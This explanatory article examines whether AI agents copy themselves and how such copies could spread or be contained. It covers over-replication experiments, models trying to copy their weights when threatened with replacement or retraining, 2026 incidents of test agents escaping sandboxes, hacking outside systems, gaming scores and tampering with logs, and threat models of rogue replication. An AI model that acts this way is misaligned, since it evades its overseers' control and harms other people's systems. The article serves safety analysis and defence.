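Zhang and colleagues write that over half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. Air and colleagues restate this as over half of the models trying to replicate, but the figure must refer to excess copies, because 18 of the 21 made at least one copy in each task. Fourteen made too many copies at least once when load was rising, and 11 did so when the service was shrinking. Some of these made too many in only one trial out of ten.

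Engineers routinely add copies of a website's software when traffic grows, and the management software in this experiment can do it automatically by a fixed rule. The agents had permission to make copies, the copies stayed on the cluster, and the instructions did not say that three would be enough. An engineer who started five to be safe would also have counted as overusing. Unneeded copies can still do damage. In one trial, a small Qwen model raised an unrelated service to ten copies, which used up resources without helping the model's own service.

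The shrinking service is more worrying, because somebody had decided to reclaim those resources and the agents worked around the decision. But their instructions were to keep the service available "despite these ongoing reductions", and the researchers scored the workaround as the correct solution, so the agents were copying themselves to complete a task. The researchers could have tested whether survival played any part by giving the same agents somebody else's database to keep running. If the agents made as many copies of the database as of themselves, we would not need to suppose that they were protecting themselves.

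The count of copies is also unreliable in this task. In one log, Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly raised its number of copies to nine, yet its total over ten trials is zero. The measure apparently leaves out copies in the original group, so a zero doesn't mean that the model refrained from copying itself.

A variation on the rising-load task gives better evidence about obedience. Zhang and colleagues told four of the agents that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made copies in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in all ten, according to the paper's table, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly. The instruction was hard to follow literally, since any program on a cluster consumes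 some of its resources. Even so, a sensible reader would take it to forbid making copies, and two of the four agents usually made them.

The researchers then added a threat that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. With the threat, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and the other three agents copied themselves as often as before. The researchers conclude that the threat made o4-mini more likely to copy itself, but chance could easily explain a difference of one trial. They also found that reasoning reduced overuse. For Qwen3-8B under rising load, the difference was five trials versus seven, which is also weak evidence.

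Zhang and colleagues defend their simple scenarios by comparing them to crash tests, which are artificial but useful. They point out that many individual developers let agents manage their computers without the access controls that large companies use, and mention one badly configured agent that kept adding copies on a user's cluster. This is a good reason to limit how many copies an agent may start, but not much evidence that agents try to escape.

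The same laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, had reached a less alarming conclusion two months earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts the same 18 models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be used routinely, those in yellow need stronger safeguards, and development or deployment should stop for those in red. For self-replication, most models were green, some reasoning models were yellow, and none was red. The two publications are compatible if a model can make too many copies of a service and still pose a manageable risk.

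### Threats of replacement and retraining

Air and colleagues summarise two 2024 experiments that came closer to testing whether models copy themselves to survive. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when given information that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers staged these opportunities, and no real weights left a developer's computers.

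In the control condition, without the threat of retraining, the same model almost never tried to copy itself. The experiment therefore shows that a particular conflict can bring out the behaviour, but it doesn't show a standing urge to escape. A retrained model would also keep running, only with different rules, and copying the old weights would preserve the old ones. The behaviour is therefore a better fit for Omohundro's prediction that systems will guard their goals than for a simple drive to stay alive.

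These models are now old, and later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which found that language models can resist being shut down. According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the models had become much better at the tasks involved. Air and colleagues infer that current systems may not have persistent motives to replicate.

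UK AISI's finding is reassuring about ordinary conditions, but it can't rule out rare behaviour. If an agent makes no attempt in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attempts in a million runs. The tests may also have given the models little reason to copy themselves, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

### The break-ins of 2026

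In July 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without being told to. Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two models were involved, and the more capable one, which OpenAI used only for internal research, was mainly responsible, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

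The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals to measure what they could do. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company* reports that they broke into Hugging Face because they had concluded that it might hold the answers. Three outside investigators later spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had also led the 2024 experiment on retraining. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating,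 and even tried to tamper with logs.

These facts don't establish whether an agent copied a model's weights. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication, but they were running in separate test environments, so their number is not evidence that they had multiplied. Breaking into a library of models is also different from copying one's own weights into it. OpenAI says it has since tightened access to model weights, a sensible precaution whether or not any agent reached them.

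The incident supports one part of Omohundro's argument, the prediction in his talk that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve. These agents did so for days in pursuit of a test score. They were trying to succeed at the test, or to appear to, and nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that they were trying to avoid being switched off. An agent that behaved like this might well have tried to copy its weights if doing so had helped with the score.

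The behaviour occurred more than once. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and that its agents had also entered other outside systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe break-ins by Anthropic's models as well. In another case, covered in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026), models invented fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. As reported, this case is not self-replication, because getting code onto somebody's computer is much easier than installing a working copy of the model that wrote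 it.

METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in more depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances. A developer could test the second question for self-replication by repeating the exercise on a sealed network where the agents can reach a dummy weights file. If the agents copied the file only when it improved their score, they would be copying for a task. If they also copied it after learning that they were about to be replaced, when copying no longer affected their score, that would be much stronger evidence of copying to survive than any of the 2026 incidents provides.

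## Why is self-replication treated as a separate danger?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all. It could not have stopped them all if they had installed copies of themselves on other people's machines. UK AISI calls uncontrollable replication by AI agents a "critical safety risk", and its concerns apply whether an agent copies itself to finish a task, to survive, or because a criminal told it to. No single switch turns off all the copies, and the developer can't withdraw them. The copies can also multiply without anyone's help, and selection may favour those that are hardest to remove.

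### No single off switch

A misbehaving program on one computer stops when somebody turns off that computer. To stop a program that has spread, defenders have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues point out. Suppose the defenders have a 99% chance of finding and removing any given copy, and the searches are independent. They have a 37% chance of removing every copy if there are 100, and about one chance in 23,000 if there are 1,000.

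Finding one copy helps defenders find the others, because exact copies have identical weights and defenders know what file to look for. But Palisade's agents set up the surrounding software differently each time, and copies may run on machines with many different owners. The four machines in Palisade's chain were in four countries and came from three cloud companies, so no single court could have ordered all of them switched off.

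Some self-copying programs could still be shut off from one place. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a kind that runs on commercial AI services using logins it steals, instead of carrying its own model weights, so the provider could cut it off.

### Survival after the developer withdraws the model

If a developer discovers that a closed model is dangerous, it can stop running the model, but this works only while all the copies are on its own servers. Once the weights leave those servers, verifying that nobody has copied them further would be extremely difficult, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. A weights file on an unplugged hard disk uses no electricity and sends no traffic, and someone could load it years later and run the model again.

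Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba with Qwen3.6-27B, can't recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it, whether or not the model can copy itself. However, a person who downloads a model chooses what it does, can stop it, and is responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a population of agents that outlives its original task and keeps running without anybody's authorisation. Nobody would be responsible for those copies or have a list of where they were.

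### When the numbers grow by themselves

Security researchers have long modelled ordinary malware as an epidemic, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes, and the same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI agent. Let R be the average number of working copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it:

R = attempts per day × success rate × days until removal

If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the population dies out. If R is above 1, the population grows.

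Suppose each copy makes one attempt a day and lasts ten days. With a 6% success rate, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 1 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so 100 copies produce 60, then 36, then 22. With a 33% success rate, R is 3.3, and 100 copies produce 330, then 1,089, then 3,594. To stop the growth in the second case, defenders would have to either prevent about 70% of the new copies, since 30% of 3.3 is about 1, or remove each copy within three days instead of ten.

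These numbers only illustrate the threshold. The success rates come from Palisade's deliberately weak test servers, and the ten days comes from Mandiant's figure for detecting ordinary intrusions. The one attempt a day is an assumption. A copy in Palisade's tests needed an hour at most to replicate, so it could make many attempts a day if it could find enough targets. But TechRadar reports that a worm has to trade speed against stealth. A copy that makes ten attempts a day and gets caught after one day has the same R as a copy that makes one attempt a day for ten days, but the faster copy's descendants would multiply about ten times as quickly.

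Luck also matters while there are few copies. At a 12% success rate, R is 1.2, which is enough for a large population to grow. But a line that starts with a single copy dies out about 65% of the time, because the first few copies may all fail. A defender who acts in the first days therefore has a much better chance of ending the problem.

R gives the size of the next generation but not how soon it arrives. At the 33% success rate, the population adds about 33% a day and loses about 10%, so it doubles roughly every three days. If a coordinated clean-up removes 99% of the copies, the survivors have to multiply a hundredfold to restore the old population. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days. If the clean-up removes 99.9%, recovery takes 30 days. Each tenfold reduction in the number of survivors delays recovery by only ten days, unless defenders also bring R below 1 by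 fixing the weaknesses that let the copies in.

Even programs that replicate slowly can recover. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that a network of hijacked household devices could keep growing if each device infected enough others, even if it grew more slowly than some ordinary malware. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes a passage in which the company wants people to make their systems harder for such programs to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

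### Running out of machines

This model's biggest omission is that suitable machines are scarce and each new copy takes one. In the model, the thousandth target is as easy to find as the first.

Suppose there are 10,000 such machines. When copies occupy 70% of them, only 30% of attempts reach a free machine, which cuts R from 3.3 to about 1, so the population stops growing at around 7,000. Starting from one copy, the population would come close to that limit in about seven weeks.

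*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a similar limit for a malicious text that spreads between AI agents without copying any model. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and even if the text takes hold in only 40% of them, the infection levels off at about 95% of all agents. The level is this high because the projection assumes that operators clean up only 5% of infected agents per cycle. Spreading the text also doesn't require finding a machine with a powerful processor, so most of the limits on copying a model don't apply.

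Both calculations assume that a machine becomes vulnerable again after somebody cleans it. If owners also repair the weakness, the supply of vulnerable machines shrinks and the population of copies eventually dies out. Repairs work less well against a program that can look for a different weakness in the same machine, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did.

### What if the copies cooperate?

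The simple model also treats each copy as working alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if copies help one another. Their starting equation has the same threshold as R:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

N is the number of agents, and dN/dt is how fast it changes. An attempt to add agents takes time τ and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. During that time, a share μ of the existing agents disappears. The population grows when q is above μ/κ. If attempts take a day, each success adds one agent, and 10% of agents disappear each day, the threshold is 10%. The population would then shrink at the 6% success rate and grow at the 33% rate.

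In this equation, the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the agents share discoveries and divide up the search for a way in, so that a larger group succeeds more often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate that a laboratory measured with N₀ agents, and β measures how much agents gain from working together. Small groups may now shrink while large ones grow, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after W. C. Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

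In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate, below the 20% needed for growth. Despite this apparently reassuring result, a population above roughly 463 agents would grow if β is 0.035, which means that each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%.

That threshold is extremely sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. Halving β raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling β lowers it to 86. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on tasks related to hacking cover groups of at most 16. They present their model to show that a threshold could exist and don't claim that any current population is near one.

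Several assumptions also favour growth: that one successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the whole population, that machines never run short, and that a large population is no more likely than a small one to attract attention. The last seems especially doubtful, since 10,000 cooperating agents have to exchange messages that defenders could notice.

Cooperation also makes the regrowth problem less severe. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and the threshold is 463. A clean-up that removes 99% leaves 100 agents, which are too few to sustain themselves, so they die out. In the simple model, the same 100 survivors would restore the population within three weeks. If cooperation matters as much as Crawley and Tanaka suppose, a large population is more dangerous than tests of small groups suggest, but a big enough clean-up could eliminate it permanently.

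### Would selection favour copies that are hard to remove?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection, earn money or resist interference will outcompete the others. Over time, this would produce systems adapted to survive and spread, and people would pass a "point of no return" after which they could not restore control.

This argument holds only if copies can differ and pass on their differences. As Hintze explains, an agent that copies its weights exactly does not evolve, but its instructions, notes and harness can still change from one copy to the next. In one of Anthropic's tests, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The later instances did better because they inherited what earlier ones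 had learned, which can bring improvement much faster than random changes do. If the success rate of copying rose by as much, R would nearly double.

A clean-up also changes the population even without inheritance, because the surviving copies will mostly be on machines that nobody monitors or whose owners don't respond to warnings. A second clean-up by the same methods would therefore probably remove a smaller share than the first. The 20-day regrowth example is slightly misleading because the survivors are unlikely to be a random 1%.

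Selection doesn't necessarily favour harmful behaviour. A copy that disrupts a hospital attracts attention, while one that uses a little of a neglected server's power may last for years. The "point of no return" is also uncertain, because a population of any size will die out if defenders keep R below 1 for long enough. They may fail because the effort is too expensive or because governments don't cooperate, but copying alone doesn't make control impossible to restore.

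### METR's rogue replication model

In November 2024, METR set out a threat model called rogue replication. Air and colleagues summarise it as a distinct class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The idea grew out of earlier work on *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA), for which METR tested agents in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Drawing on METR's work, *The Closing Window* lists three abilities such a system would have: obtaining computing power, copying its weights to new servers, and adapting to new problems, including attempts to shut it down.

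The ability to adapt to shutdown attempts has the least evidence, because nobody tried to remove the copies in the experiments so far. The tests measured the success rate used to calculate R, but not the number of days until removal.

An agent that earns money can also spread by renting computers instead of breaking into them, and its growth then depends on its profit. Suppose a copy runs on a graphics processor that rents for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earns $60 a day from online work. The remaining $24 covers two-thirds of a second copy's daily rent. If the copy earns only $30 a day, it can't cover its own rent. TechRadar reports that Anthropic considered an AI worm that covers its costs by selling its services on a freelancing site. No experiment described here has shown that an agent can do this reliably, and thousands of copies selling the same services would push the price down.

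Other developers used similar threat models. Pan and colleagues list OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation" alongside METR's ARA, which also influenced Anthropic. Some companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies.

More recently, METR has studied *rogue deployments* inside AI companies, in which a model runs on its developer's computers without permission. Discussing this work in 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin says a model might do this because developers train models to solve problems aggressively by whatever means they can find. An agent inside a company already has access to weights, chips and electricity, so it avoids most of the obstacles that an agent copying itself onto outside machines would face. But it depends on machines that one company can switch off. If it then moved its weights elsewhere, the situation would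 be much harder to reverse.

### The case that this is only malware

Copying does no harm by itself. A copied agent that translates documents on somebody's spare server wastes electricity and may break the law, but it doesn't endanger anyone. *The Closing Window*, which takes the danger very seriously, grants that some replicating systems might spread widely but be unable to cause large-scale harm. According to Live Science, researchers argued in September 2025 that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy.

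Ordinary malware has copied itself for decades without a language model. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that Palisade's agent was "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. It was tiny compared with any useful language model, so it could spread faster and run on far more machines. Bonifacic (2026) concludes in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems.

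Even malware that persists without a human operator is not new. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still infecting computers years after its creators had stopped using it. A criminal who wants help from AI can run one model on a rented server and have it direct ordinary malware, instead of installing a model on every machine, much as GLM-5.2 directed the installations in Anthropic's test from a separate server.

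Stolen computing power is also small compared with what companies use lawfully. The two million hijacked devices that Anthropic considered would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 chips, while a single large AI data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips of that kind. Defenders who use AI to find and repair weaknesses can therefore run far more of it, on better hardware, than the self-replicating copies can.

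On this view, self-replicating AI deserves attention from security specialists but doesn't need its own category. Jeff Watkins, the consultant who thought the largest models were too big to replicate for now, ranked it as probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief who suspected "vendor exaggeration", said of Anthropic's experiments that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

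The sceptics are probably right about today's systems, but their argument about computing power is weaker than it seems, because software can do damage without much computing power. NotPetya did very little computing on each machine, and a population of AI agents could also do great damage with less computing power than a data centre.

Guan and colleagues also identify an economic difference from earlier malware. Until now, an attacker could either pay experts to tailor an attack to one valuable target or release a worm that tried the same few attacks everywhere. Their worm tailors its attacks as it spreads, and it runs on stolen computers, so each extra victim costs the attacker nothing. A program that can find new ways in may also last longer. Conficker could use only its built-in methods, so it ran short of machines as people updated or replaced theirs.

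It is unclear how likely this is. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told reporters that the chance of AI models spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The sceptics' comparison is useful even if the danger proves real, because defenders already know how to repair flaws, separate networks and take down botnets, all of which reduce R.

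### Copying and improving are different dangers

The 2010 Scientific American article treated self-replication as a step on the way to better machines. Later threat models, as Pan and colleagues describe them, separate self-replication from self-improvement. A system that copies itself has the same abilities in more places. A system that improves itself may gain new abilities while staying on one computer, where its owner can still switch it off. Some risks need only one of the two:

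| Risk | Does it need copying? | Does it need self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps running after its developer withdraws it | Yes | No |
| An AI worm disrupts computers on a large scale | Yes | No |
| A system inside a company becomes too capable for its developer to supervise | No | Yes |
| A population keeps spreading for many years as defences improve | Yes | Usually |
| Systems outside anyone's control overtake lawful developers | Yes | Yes |

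Spreading will get harder for a population with fixed abilities, because owners repair the flaws it uses and defenders get newer models while the copies keep their old one. In the earlier example, R falls from 3.3 to 1 once better defences cut the success rate from 33% to 10%. The copies could delay this by passing on notes, as in Anthropic's test, or by installing a stronger open-weight model published by someone else. Installing a new model would improve the population without any self-improvement, but that model might refuse to continue or might pursue something else.

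Overtaking lawful developers would be far more difficult. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working closely together for weeks or months. Hijacked televisions can't do that, and if the copies seized enough data-centre chips, someone would very likely notice. The copies could improve their harness and instructions with far less computing power, but lawful developers can do the same and also train better models.

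This comparison would change if governments and companies agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. The agreement would not bind copies outside their control, and even if those copies improved themselves slowly, they could eventually surpass the developers' paused models. A pause would therefore be riskier if such copies already existed. However, the copies would still need chips to keep improving, and governments strong enough to enforce a pause could probably also restrict who gets new ones.

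## Can a self-copying program be contained, and what do current rules require?

A self-copying AI system is much easier to contain before its first copy leaves the developer's computers. Until then, one organisation owns every machine involved and can control the network, the weights and what the agent may do. Afterwards, somebody has to find the copies and get the many owners of the machines running them to act.

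### Before the first outside copy

The developer of a closed model has to protect its weights from thieves, from its own staff and from the model itself. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but the computers that run the model must be able to decrypt it. Limiting outgoing data also slows theft, because model files are large. With a limit of 10 GB a day, copying out a 1,000 GB model takes at least 100 days. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the company's 2025 safety policy, suggests making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. That would also hinder an agent that works inside the company with an employee's permissions.

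Developers also have to isolate their tests, and in July 2026 two companies disclosed that they had failed to do so. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models got out without one because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

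The two failures need different remedies. To catch a connection left open by mistake, a developer can check before each test whether anything outside responds. No checklist can rule out an unknown flaw, so the developer also has to limit what an escaped agent could take, for example by keeping the weights and the keys to other systems well away from the test machines.

Deployed agents need limits too. An agent that translates documents doesn't need to be able to rent servers or spend money. But customers pay for agents partly because agents can do many things without asking, so every restriction makes them harder to sell.

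OpenAI tightened its precautions while developing its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes layers of protection that start with sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during research and continue with alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse.

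Layers of containment are most effective when they fail independently. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But an agent skilled enough at hacking to get through one layer is more likely than average to get through the next, so the true failure rate would be higher.

### After a copy gets out

Defenders then have to find the copies, cut off their computing power and money, and fix the weaknesses that let them in. Who can help depends on what the copies need to run. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few small text files and use a model on someone else's server, so the company that runs the model can close their accounts. If a copy runs its own model on a rented server, the cloud company can switch it off, and a bank or payment company can freeze the money for the rent. If it runs on a hijacked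 machine, defenders need the machine's owner or internet provider to act.

Sites that distribute model weights, such as Hugging Face, could help a little by blocking downloads like those in some of Palisade's runs. Air and colleagues saw these downloads most often with Opus 4.6. Blocking them would not affect copies that already had the weights.

Defenders can shrink the population without perfecting any of these measures. In the earlier example, each copy made 3.3 new ones. If defenders cut the number of attempts, the success rate and the copies' survival time by a third each, that number falls to 0.98, just below the 1 needed to keep the population steady.

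### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that was supposed to spread quietly and use little of each computer's time. Each copy checked whether the machine was already infected and usually stopped if it was. Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made the worm carry on anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine, and the duplicates piled up until computers became unusable.

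The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, though that figure began as little more than a guess. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. Most sites recovered within several days. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, so they did not receive the fixes, which were sent over the same network.

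Morris lost control because he got one number wrong, and he had no way to recall the worm. The author of an AI replicator could easily make a similar mistake. But the Morris worm was unusually easy to stop. It ran on only two types of computer and used a handful of flaws, so one set of repairs worked everywhere. It was also easy to notice, because copies piled up on its hosts and overloaded them. An AI replicator is less likely to do this, because a second copy of a large model usually wouldn't fit on the same machine.

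### Conficker

In October 2008, about a month before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the main flaw the worm used. Millions of people had not installed the patch. In January 2009, the security firm F-Secure estimated that Conficker had infected about 9 million computers.

The next month, Microsoft joined other companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses in what became the Conficker Working Group. The worm checked a list of web addresses for instructions from its author. The list changed every day, so the group registered or blocked the addresses first. When the author lengthened the list from 250 addresses a day to 50,000, the group enlisted address registries in more than 100 countries. This largely prevented the author from using the infected machines.

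In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found that the worm was still on nearly a million machines, six years after the group had taken over the addresses. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. The number of infected machines fell from 9 million to 1 million in six years, halving about every two years, though the two counts used different methods. Cleaning up the infected machines seemed to take even longer than replacing computers that ran Windows XP.

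The group's main success would be hard to repeat against an AI replicator, because each copy can carry its instructions. In Palisade's chain across four countries, every copy passed the original instructions to the next, so there was no channel to block.

The failure to clean up is more likely to recur, at least on household devices, because people seldom repair a machine that seems to work. Copies on data-centre processors should be removed sooner, because the owners would want their computing power back.

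Patches were a weaker defence against traditional worms than Guan and colleagues imply. They contrast those worms, which patches could halt, with their adaptive worm, which makes patches less effective. CleverHans, their research group's website, uses the example of WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries by exploiting a single flaw. But patches for both WannaCry and Conficker were available before the worms spread, and many people didn't install them.

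### Why open weights change the question

Guarding a developer's servers doesn't contain an open-weight model, because an agent can download the model without stealing it and the developer can't recall it. Safety training is also easy to remove. In 2023, Palisade director Jeffrey Ladish and three colleagues reported that they had removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, without much loss of ability.

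The developer's main chance to contain such a model is therefore before publication, when it can test whether the model copies itself and withhold the weights if the result is alarming. If another developer publishes a similar model a few months later, withholding them only delays the problem.

There is also a good case for openness. Most of what researchers know about self-replication comes from open models, because nobody outside the companies can test whether a closed model would copy its own weights. Defenders such as hospitals can run an open model on their own computers to look for security flaws, without sending confidential data to a supplier or depending on a service that might refuse the work. Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who may use advanced AI.

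In July 2024 the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Researchers had not yet shown that open models could copy themselves, but the conclusion still makes sense for models already published, since a ban would not remove them. For future models, a delay may be more useful than a ban. Security teams that get a model several months before it is published can use it to find and repair the flaws that its copies would exploit.

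### Preparing for replicators that are "here to stay"

In October 2026, Anthropic advised hardening systems but also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

Anthropic does not claim to know what form a replicator would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes three possibilities: a "digital slime mold" that lives on insecure devices, a skilled hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that scams people for computing credits. Securing devices such as televisions would stop only the first, while data-centre security and fraud checks would matter more for the others.

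Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thought an AI worm could find its own ways into devices and would be much harder to stop if it needed no central service, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. Ciaran Martin, who had accused Anthropic of some exaggeration, still found the research technically interesting. Anthropic sells closed models, so warnings about small open ones suit its business, but the warnings could still be right.

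Ladish had gone further in May. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he said that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" once it could copy itself to thousands of computers, and that this point was approaching rapidly. If he meant that no one could remove every copy, Conficker is evidence that he was right. But defenders could still help a great deal by reducing the number of copies from millions to thousands. The remaining copies would be more dangerous than Conficker's, though, because they wouldn't need an author to direct them.

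Some of the rules that would help most with hardening don't mention AI. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates. Anthropic's simulated devices accepted commands without a password, the sort of weakness these laws address. Enforcing the laws against sellers of off-brand television boxes will be difficult, and the boxes already in people's homes may never get an update.

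### How Anthropic's threshold changed

AI companies also set conditions for themselves. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the first version relied on "if-then" commitments, which required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

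Autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the original triggers. A model that reached the threshold would have needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger defences against the theft of model weights.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require those safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had adopted the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since come to believe that replication, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

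Anthropic defined the new checkpoint as the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The checkpoint did not test copying directly, but Anthropic regarded it as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities such as autonomous replication. The company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

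Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer has a threshold for autonomous replication. Its thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, opportunities to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. The change log calls this version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for leaving replication out. An escape might still count as sabotage, but only if it substantially and irreversibly raised the chance of a later global catastrophe.

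The change had limited practical effect. Anthropic had already introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, and version 3.0 commits it to maintaining or improving them. Those protections make it harder for anyone, including the model itself, to take the model's weights.

However, a May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that its main threat models did not depend on theft. This leaves a gap, because an AI agent working inside the company with access to its systems is in much the same position as an insider, and taking the weights matters a great deal if the threat is self-replication.

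Version 3.0 also weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic now says it can't commit to its most ambitious safety recommendations unless other developers follow them too, because the least careful companies would set the pace if Anthropic paused alone. It still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic had published four further revisions by 8 July 2026.

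### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy", one of its tracked risks. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, so OpenAI must test for it and have safeguards ready when a model reaches a set level. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests but sets no level at which it would have to hold back a model.

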